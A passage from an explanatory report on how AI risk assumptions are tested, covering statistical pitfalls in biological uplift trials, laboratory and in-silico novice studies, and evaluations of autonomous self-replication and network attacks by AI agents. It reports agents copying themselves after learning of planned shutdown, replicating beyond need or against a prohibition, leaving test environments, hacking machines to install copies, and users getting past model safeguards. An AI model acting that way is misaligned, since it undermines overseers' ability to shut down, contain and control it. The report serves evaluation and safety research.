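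Evaluators usually make more than one comparison. If they run 20 independent tests on a model that adds nothing, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The *Bonferroni correction* limits that chance to at most 5 per cent by dividing the 5 per cent among the tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25 per cent.

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and want researchers to report raw and corrected p-values along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. It is usually better to reduce the need for correction by choosing one main outcome before the trial and treating the others as supporting evidence.

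Researchers can make that choice binding through *pre-registration*, which means filing the question, main outcome, sample size and analysis in a dated record before collecting data. Pre-registration is best known for guarding against fishing, where someone tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. It also guards against a problem that matters more here, where someone who wants a reassuring result splits the data into many comparisons and corrects for all of them until nothing is significant. Because a detailed plan could reveal dangerous methods, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes run a restricted register and have independent experts review each plan.

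In *blinded scoring*, the people who grade the work don't know which group it came from, so their expectations about AI can't affect the scores. Blinding is easy when the work is a tube of cells but harder with written answers, because graders may recognise a chatbot's style.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

All these problems came up in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study tested whether GPT-4 improved people's access to information about known biological threats, compared with the internet alone. It did not test whether the model could help anyone design a new threat or physically make one.

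OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet, so each of the four conditions had 25 people. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers blind, on scales from 1 to 10.

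With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither increase was statistically significant after correction. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it had chosen as a level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences weren't significant either. OpenAI summarised the findings as "at most a mild uplift".

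OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction for multiple comparisons. It had tested five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty) on each of five tasks in both groups, for a total of fifty comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, each needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people per condition, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, would then have only about a one in three chance of reaching significance, compared with nearly 90 per cent without the correction.

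Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. He wrote that it is for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought that by using the correction OpenAI had hidden, probably by mistake, a result it should have treated as significant. Walsh (2024) reports that this was the central objection to the study, and adds that the same score differences could have been significant with many more participants.

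Marcus is right about the main question, but the case for dropping the correction is weaker if researchers chose total accuracy as the main outcome after seeing the data, and OpenAI did not report naming one in advance. Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test and no correction, which would have settled the matter.

Some of his other arguments are less convincing. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent, because the same people did every task. If slightly stronger experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would tend to be ahead on all of them. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't named its statistical test, but OpenAI did identify one-sided t-tests in its appendix, and it repeated the analysis with another method.

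Marcus pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it. With only five people reaching that level, a split at least this uneven in GPT-4's favour would occur about 17 per cent of the time even if GPT-4 made no difference. The 90 per cent interval for the uplift runs from about −3 to 28 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no help and with GPT-4 bringing more than a quarter of experts up to the level of concern. A non-significant result can't support a claim of "at most a mild uplift", because that claim is about the upper end of the interval.

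The scoring may have made real differences harder to see. Anyone who missed an early step received no credit for more advanced steps in that category, because OpenAI reasoned that a real attempt would fail at that point too. But Walsh observes that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score much like someone who got everything wrong, so the results could fail to show partial help from the model.

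OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It also wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, although false negatives may be far worse when testing whether a model is dangerous. Cost and time limited the number of participants. Safety did too, because each repetition would teach more people about biological threats, so evaluators in this field can't always fix low statistical power by recruiting more people.

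The study's main problem was that it had no threshold for a meaningful uplift, which recruiting more people would not have solved. OpenAI intended the evaluation as a "tripwire" that would signal when a model increased access to dangerous information, but wrote that it didn't know what size of increase would be meaningful and that finding a threshold needed more work. Without one, even a perfectly precise estimate of the experts' 0.88 uplift could not have shown whether the increase was large enough to matter. If OpenAI had set the threshold at one point on the accuracy scale, 0.88 would have been just below it, but with so few people the interval would almost certainly have extended past it, leaving the result unresolved.

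In the Active Site laboratory trial, by contrast, Hong and colleagues pre-registered a single main outcome and planned the sample size for 90 per cent power. Staff scored the work blind, and the researchers fixed the analysis before learning who had been in which group. But so few participants finished that the trial had much less power than planned.

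## What did tests of AI help with laboratory skills find?

The fullest public test of a single assumption about biological misuse is the Active Site trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. It tested whether novices could use a chatbot to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. People with chatbots completed the whole sequence of work no more often than people with only the internet. However, they tended to get further through it, and so few people finished that the main result doesn't rule out a considerable effect.

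### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial had 153 participants from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Many knew some theory, since 81 per cent were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. They were probably similar to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). The organisers gave them a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three "core" tasks together served as a safe model of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was success at all three.

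An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 people to a group with language models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Those with language models could use any of the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course in using language models, so the trial measured how much the models helped people with a little practice in using them.

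Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Each participant worked under a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing them.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it started and filed the detailed analysis plan later, while they still didn't know who was in which group. They changed several criteria. On the second day, they added an easier pass mark for the warm-up task because too few people were reaching the next stage. Before anyone had submitted a cloning sample, they lowered the required amount of DNA to match what the supplied kits could produce. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't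 have chosen the new level to favour either one.

### What the participants achieved

The table combines figures from Hong and colleagues with the rates for individual tasks in Active Site's own account.

| Task | Purpose | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | Measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells alive over several generations | 68.8% | 55.3% |
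| Molecular cloning (core) | Assemble pieces of DNA into a larger one | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Make a virus that cannot replicate by itself | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | Measure how much RNA a sample contains | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **Main outcome** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The percentages for the main outcome represent four people who succeeded with models and five who succeeded without them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

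Which group had more people complete the core sequence depended on one or two participants. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, so anyone who completed both virus production and cloning had completed the core sequence. Judging by the percentages, about 14 people with models and nine without produced the virus. Of these, four with models and five without also completed cloning.

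Cell culture showed the clearest benefit. The success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with models, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second result needs some caution because it was one of several comparisons and attendance can depend on how well the work is going. However, 64 people in each group attended that often, which makes uneven drop-out a less likely explanation.

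Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant must complete one step to reach the next, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. In a statistical model of how far participants got, the probability that language models helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

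To get more from the sparse data, the team fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together after seeing the results. In this kind of model, the estimate for each task draws partly on the others, and the calculation allows for some participants being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this type, it gave a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model's assumptions are right.)

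For the core sequence, the same method gave a 1.32-fold increase, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate rose above 1 because it drew on tasks such as cell culture, where people with models did better. It deserves less weight if success at cell culture is a poor predictor of success at cloning.

### How much could the trial have missed?

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90 per cent power to detect that difference. But only about 6 per cent of participants completed the sequence. Expert advice and pilot tests had suggested that the work would be easier, and the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also expected far more successes.

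The team later recalculated the power using *odds ratios*. An odds ratio is one group's odds of success (successes divided by failures) divided by the other group's. An odds ratio of 2 means a rise from the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, and an odds ratio of 3 means a rise to about 17 per cent. The trial had roughly 73 per cent power to detect the larger rise and 36 per cent power to detect the smaller, so it would have missed a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three.

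The trial is more informative when its result is expressed in percentage points. Applying a standard formula to the published counts gives a 90 per cent interval for the uplift of about −8 to 5 points. If a developer had decided beforehand that only an uplift of at least 10 points mattered, the result would have refuted the tested assumption under these conditions. A threshold of 5 points would have left the question unresolved.

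The right measure depends on the threat model. If many people might try, even a rise in the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent matters, because it doubles the number who succeed. The trial couldn't rule out a doubling; Hong and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement, not to rule one out. If the red line is a quarter of novices being able to do the work, participants were far below it.

More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. Biologists had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. At least under these conditions, that skill was less of a bottleneck than experts had assumed, with or without AI.

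### What did the trial leave out?

Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be:

- **Obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory.** The organisers supplied both.
- **Joining the tasks together.** Participants did each task separately and never had to run the whole process from start to finish.
- **The full difficulty of the work.** Hong and colleagues simplified the cloning task, and according to Active Site the harmless virus is generally easier to build than influenza.

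Other features made it harder:

- **Time outside the laboratory.** Participants couldn't study the tasks at home or use the models between sessions.
- **Help from other people.** They couldn't ask anyone for advice, even online.
- **A longer schedule.** The trial ended after eight weeks, whether or not someone was close to finishing.
- **Better tools.** Participants used the chatbots largely as sold, without specialised biology software or anything that automates laboratory work.

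Nobody can calculate the net effect of these differences. METR writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also warn against concluding that their successful participants could set up a working laboratory or complete such a project without more help.

In the results for individual tasks, a low success rate on a late task may reflect the timetable as much as the task's difficulty or the quality of the help. Participants chose what to work on, the organisers released the tasks at different times, and only people who had already succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Someone who spent five weeks on cells had little time left for cloning.

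### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

One explanation of the result is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge. A novice may not recognise healthy cells even after a chatbot describes them. The participants' ratings partly support this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

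Participants may also have used the models badly. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined a photograph of a failed experiment. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

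Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was a particular problem in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before starting the physical work. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

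In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out how much damage this had done. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* concentrates on the choice of DNA pieces, which is done entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials chose the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as though nearly all the failures had happened during the hands-on lab work.

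The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41 per cent, about double the 21 per cent implied by the original coding (12 of 56).

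If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed cloning. This is a generous estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice seems to have been a serious obstacle in this task, and better models could remove it without teaching anyone manual skills.

The reanalysis also found that newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models coped much less well with poorly written prompts. The researchers infer that a future trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on what the models write. A trial with novices would have to show how much the better advice helps them complete the laboratory work.

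### The same question at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI (a company that supplies and tests AI training data), appeared in the same month as the Active Site trial and came to a much more worrying conclusion. It tested the assumption that novices with language models can solve difficult biological problems on a computer, or "in silico". The study used eight sets of tasks, including questions about virology and genetics and longer problems that required programming. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest ones.

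The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with models or without.

The main finding was that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being correct as novices without them (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.5-fold. The cell culture result in the Active Site trial corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8.

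| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | — |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | — | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | — | 27.8% | — | 21.1% (best) |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. On several sets, the novices did worse than the models alone. In molecular biology, for example, they could have scored higher by submitting the best model's answers unchanged. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, was an exception, but some participants found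 its questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Most participants (83.1 per cent) checked the models' answers, and about half were uncertain when models gave conflicting answers. In the benchmark tasks, people who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Deferring is sensible when the model is usually right, but it would be a poor strategy in a cloning experiment where the model has recommended the wrong DNA.

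On a long virology design task, people with models scored slightly lower than people without them (53.4 against 58.2 per cent). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. They had also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version of the task, and some models had refused to help. The result still illustrates that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

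The models in this study had their normal safeguards, unlike those in the Active Site trial. Of the participants who used them, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. But some participants had experience testing language models, so the figure may be too high for ordinary novices.

### Why both results can hold

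The two studies used similar models from the same year, and both compared them with the internet alone, but they measured different outcomes. The computer study scored participants on their answers, so a novice who recognised a good answer, or simply trusted one, could submit it and get credit. In the laboratory study, participants who had a correct answer still had to act on it for days before finding out whether it had worked.

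The laboratory trial also had a much more demanding main outcome. Participants had to succeed at three tasks, two of which had failure rates above 80 per cent. Suppose that, without a model, 30 per cent of novices have a correct plan for a task and a fifth of those can carry it out, so 6 per cent finish. If a model raises the first figure to 60 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, 12 per cent finish. A test of planning would show a large effect, but a laboratory trial the size of Active Site's would fail to detect the increase in completion about two times in three.

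This explanation is incomplete, because choosing DNA pieces for cloning was also planning, and about half of the participants with models who got that far chose the wrong pieces or used the wrong method. The way the problems reached participants probably made a difference. In the computer study, participants started with prewritten questions that they could paste into a chatbot. In the laboratory, they had to realise that there was a question, find the relevant information and describe the problem themselves. A novice is likely to do this badly, and poor prompts easily led the 2025 models to give worse answers.

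The studies also differed in their participants. In the computer study, everyone who did the coding tasks could already program, and the largest gain was on one of those tasks, where the average score rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent. Perhaps the safest reading is that the models of 2025 helped novices a great deal with well-posed problems, but much less when the novices also had to pose the problems and do the physical work.

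### Smaller tests of related assumptions

Before the Active Site trial's results came out, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested nearly the same assumption. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model had no effect, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. The published totals for two attempts don't add up for the internet group, so the first-attempt results are more reliable.

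An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The pilot's observations are more useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but some participants lost time reading its very long replies.

One recommendation from the pilot is to divide a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Active Site allowed this only in part. A segmented trial would show more clearly which steps the models help with, but its organisers would have to estimate separately how many people could complete the steps in sequence.

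Anthropic has tested an earlier step in the chain, whether a model helps novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to *LLM Novice Uplift*, Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and the Claude 4 models found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections. Some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. That is too few to show that a model is safe, but a developer can reasonably treat a positive result as a reason for precaution.

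Biologists use specialised software to design proteins or predict how viruses will change, and using it well normally takes expertise but little manual skill. RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that AI agents can choose and run such software for someone who lacks that expertise. Many of the seven models scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario.

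The agents could also run two such tools, though most couldn't do so consistently. Their failures often came from mistakes in handling data or in working without supervision. Giving them more biological detail in the prompt didn't reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what information an agent needs. The leading commercial models often refused the tasks or had their answers blocked, particularly when viral proteins were involved, so those cases provide little evidence of what the models could do. No novices took part, so the study didn't measure how much an agent would help one.

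### Can trials keep up with the models?

Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants on days 28 and 35, too late for most of the work. By the time the results appeared, the models most participants had used were already being replaced.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers run on every model. It points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are there. But dividing the same participants among more models would leave fewer people using each one, and Active Site's groups were already too small. The plan also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial has a worrying result, so it doesn't suit models with published weights.

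Developers are also adding tests of laboratory work that don't need human participants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. This is closer to laboratory troubleshooting than a written exam is, and developers can repeat it for every new model. However, a novice using the agent would still have to run the experiment and give it the right data.

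## How are assumptions about AI systems acting on their own tested?

In the laboratory trials, people did the work and evaluators measured how much a chatbot helped them. In some threat models, the AI system acts on its own. It might break into a company's network, copy itself onto machines it isn't authorized to use, or take over the research that produces its successors. Evaluators then test an assumption about what the system can do alone, so they don't need to recruit novices or a comparison group that uses a search engine.

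Trials also become cheap to repeat. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Active Site trial cost as much as about 11,000 such runs. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a success would put the true success rate below about 1 per cent, and they would cost roughly $50,000. The main expense is the network, which AISI spent five months building.

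Elicitation also changes, because evaluators have no human attacker's budget to match. They usually look for the most the system can do, but they rarely find that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models, reports no plateau in the gains from extra computing power. In separate work, AISI spent two weeks improving one model's prompts and tools, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI also runs some tests with open internet access and the developer's filters off, because a capable attacker might work under the same conditions. One reason for caution is that agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026.

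Some tests deliberately measure less than a model can do. To track progress over time, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the task length at which they would start to fail. The cap makes models comparable, but a developer that wants to know whether a model has crossed a red line shouldn't rely on the capped score.

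### Can it, and would it?

With no human attacker, the threat model needs a link for the system's own behaviour:

P(harm) = P(the system tries) × P(it succeeds | it tries)

In a capability test, evaluators tell the system to do the task, so they learn only whether it can do it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that a perfect score on its self-replication tests would not mean that a model would attempt to copy itself spontaneously.

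Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure the first term. They gave 21 models ordinary jobs managing computer services, such as keeping response times low during a surge in demand, without telling them to replicate. An agent could cope with the surge by adding copies of itself. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten trials, so a test of whether they could replicate would have given them identical scores. But Qwen made more copies than the job needed in every trial, for a total of 66, while Claude made 20 in total and never more than the job needed.

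A model's measured propensity depends on its instructions and on what is being measured, however. In a variant of the task, the researchers told agents not to use the shared computing resources, an instruction that conflicted with their assigned job. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial, so it looked much worse on obedience to a prohibition than it had on surplus copies, where it seemed restrained. Adding copies of an overloaded service is also routine administration, so making too many of them is a long way from escaping human control.

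Rare behaviour is hard to catch by testing. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself without permission once in every 100,000 tasks (an invented figure). Evaluators who ran 3,000 realistic scenarios would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. If a company's agents performed a million tasks a day, they would make about ten attempts daily.

This is a good reason to test capability first. If the system can't succeed, how often it would try matters much less, and the developer has an inability argument. METR gave a similar reason in June 2026 for focusing on capability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, and expects alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) to matter more as capabilities improve.

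### The claim that a red line had been passed

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI models had crossed one of the field's best-known red lines by replicating themselves. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both of which anyone can download. They connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". They defined success as a separate working copy that kept running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

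The team supplied almost everything else. Each system started in a folder containing its own weights, program code and launch scripts, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. It had to work out what the files were for, fix problems such as missing tools, and start two programs. In three trials, Llama never worked out how to do this, and in another failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict.

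Pan and colleagues also reported that a system could avoid being shut down by replicating first. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to copy itself. The system followed that order and did not come up with the idea of surviving on its own.

Their more demanding follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems. Each had to log in to a service, obtain a second, isolated computing environment and install a copy of itself there. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. One successful model was small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer. But the researchers put the login details in the instructions, and the service granted the new environment to any system that used them.

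The headline goes well beyond what these tests show. The companies' policies treat self-replication as a red line because a system that spreads by itself might be impossible to switch off. The 2025 paper quotes those policies on "surviving autonomously" and "maintaining a network of AI agents". Such a system has to find computers that its operators don't control, pay for them or break into them, and keep running while people try to remove it. None of the Fudan systems had to do that in the main task. The first paper mentions a threat model in which the system earns money and rents hardware, but leaves it to future work.

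A more accurate headline would have been that freely available models can install and start themselves on a computer they have been given, which was still worth knowing. Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not drawn out their models' full ability in earlier tests, and had not published enough detail about their set-ups for anyone to check. This complaint is plausible because weaker models completed the whole task with a modestly improved set-up, although the tasks were not identical. The choice of models also matters, because an open model such as Llama doesn't need to steal its own weights. They are already public, so obtaining them takes almost no effort.

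The follow-up also reports cases in which a system doing an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being explicitly told to. These cases are relevant to whether a system would try this, because they show that it can happen in a situation the researchers arranged. A threat model also requires an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

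### Splitting the capability into skills

AISI's benchmark RepliBench, introduced in 2025, breaks self-replication into 20 sets of tasks that cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and persisting there. Some tasks require the model to do things that the Fudan team had made unnecessary, such as getting past a financial service's identity checks or buying time on a cloud provider's machines.

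On 11 of the 20 task sets, AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto other computers and staying there. The tests used simplified versions of the separate tasks, and AISI concluded that models were unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions, where they would have to complete the actions in sequence without being noticed.

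Systems that average 60 per cent across four stages can pose very different risks. If the stages are independent, a system with a 60 per cent chance at each would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. A system with a 90 per cent chance at two stages and 30 per cent at the other two would do so about 7 per cent of the time, and one with chances of 100, 100, 40 and 0 per cent never would. The scores for each stage are therefore more useful than the average, and the weakest stage deserves the most attention.

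AISI's models struggled to copy themselves onto new machines, whereas Qwen did something similar in nine out of ten trials at Fudan. Tests of "replication" can differ greatly in difficulty, and the conditions must account for much of the difference here, since the Fudan systems had a suitable machine, the right files and permission to use both.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research required its agents to break into another machine before installing a working copy there, which the Fudan team had not done. Palisade Research reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in only about 5 per cent, according to The Decoder. Successful copies could then attack further machines.

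The table shows what each test required of the system.

| Link in the chain | Fudan, 2024 | Fudan, 2025 | RepliBench | Palisade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Supplied | Supplied | Simplified task | Within reach for open models; closed models copied Qwen's weights |
| Obtain a machine | Supplied | Login details supplied | Simplified task | Break into a vulnerable machine |
| Copy and start the system | Tested | Tested | Simplified task | Tested |
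| Persist against removal | Not in the main task | Not in the main task | Simplified task | Not in the success rate |

The closed models in the Palisade study could not access their own weights, so Claude and GPT installed Qwen instead. The study therefore provides evidence about hacking and installing software, but not about whether Claude could obtain its own weights. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also points out that the target machines were vulnerable by design. Experts who spoke to Live Science were less concerned about systems that spread on their own than about criminals who use agents to automate familiar attacks. In that case a human supplies the motive, so the question of whether the model would carry out an attack becomes whether it would refuse the request.

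### A simulated attack on a company network

The most closely watched tests of autonomous attack are AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. These test whether a model can combine many skills without help, whereas Google DeepMind's analysis of attack chains led it to test skills separately.

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can give credit for partial progress. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system.

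In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones completely. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better.

| Range | Reported | Model | Complete solutions |
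|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
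| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would occur nearly one time in five. The first solution of Cooling Tower makes the improvement more believable. But the three successes in April were already enough to support the assumption that a model can complete such an attack alone.

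The failure at Cooling Tower in April was less informative because, as AISI noted, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. More generally, according to The Decoder, when a model fails on one of these ranges, evaluators can't tell whether it lacked cyber skill or lost its way in a long plan. The Decoder also reports that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5.

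The Last Ones was an easy target in several respects. Nobody was defending it, it had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended ones.

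AISI tested this with Zero Energy, a network with strong access controls, automated protection on individual machines, and no planted route for the attacker to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so we can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate on this network is above 78 per cent. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) says the researchers took the results to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

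The range still lacked much of what protects a real company:

- **People who respond.** There was no security team, human or automated, to investigate an alert and cut the attacker off.
- **Some built-in protection.** AISI turned off one group of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
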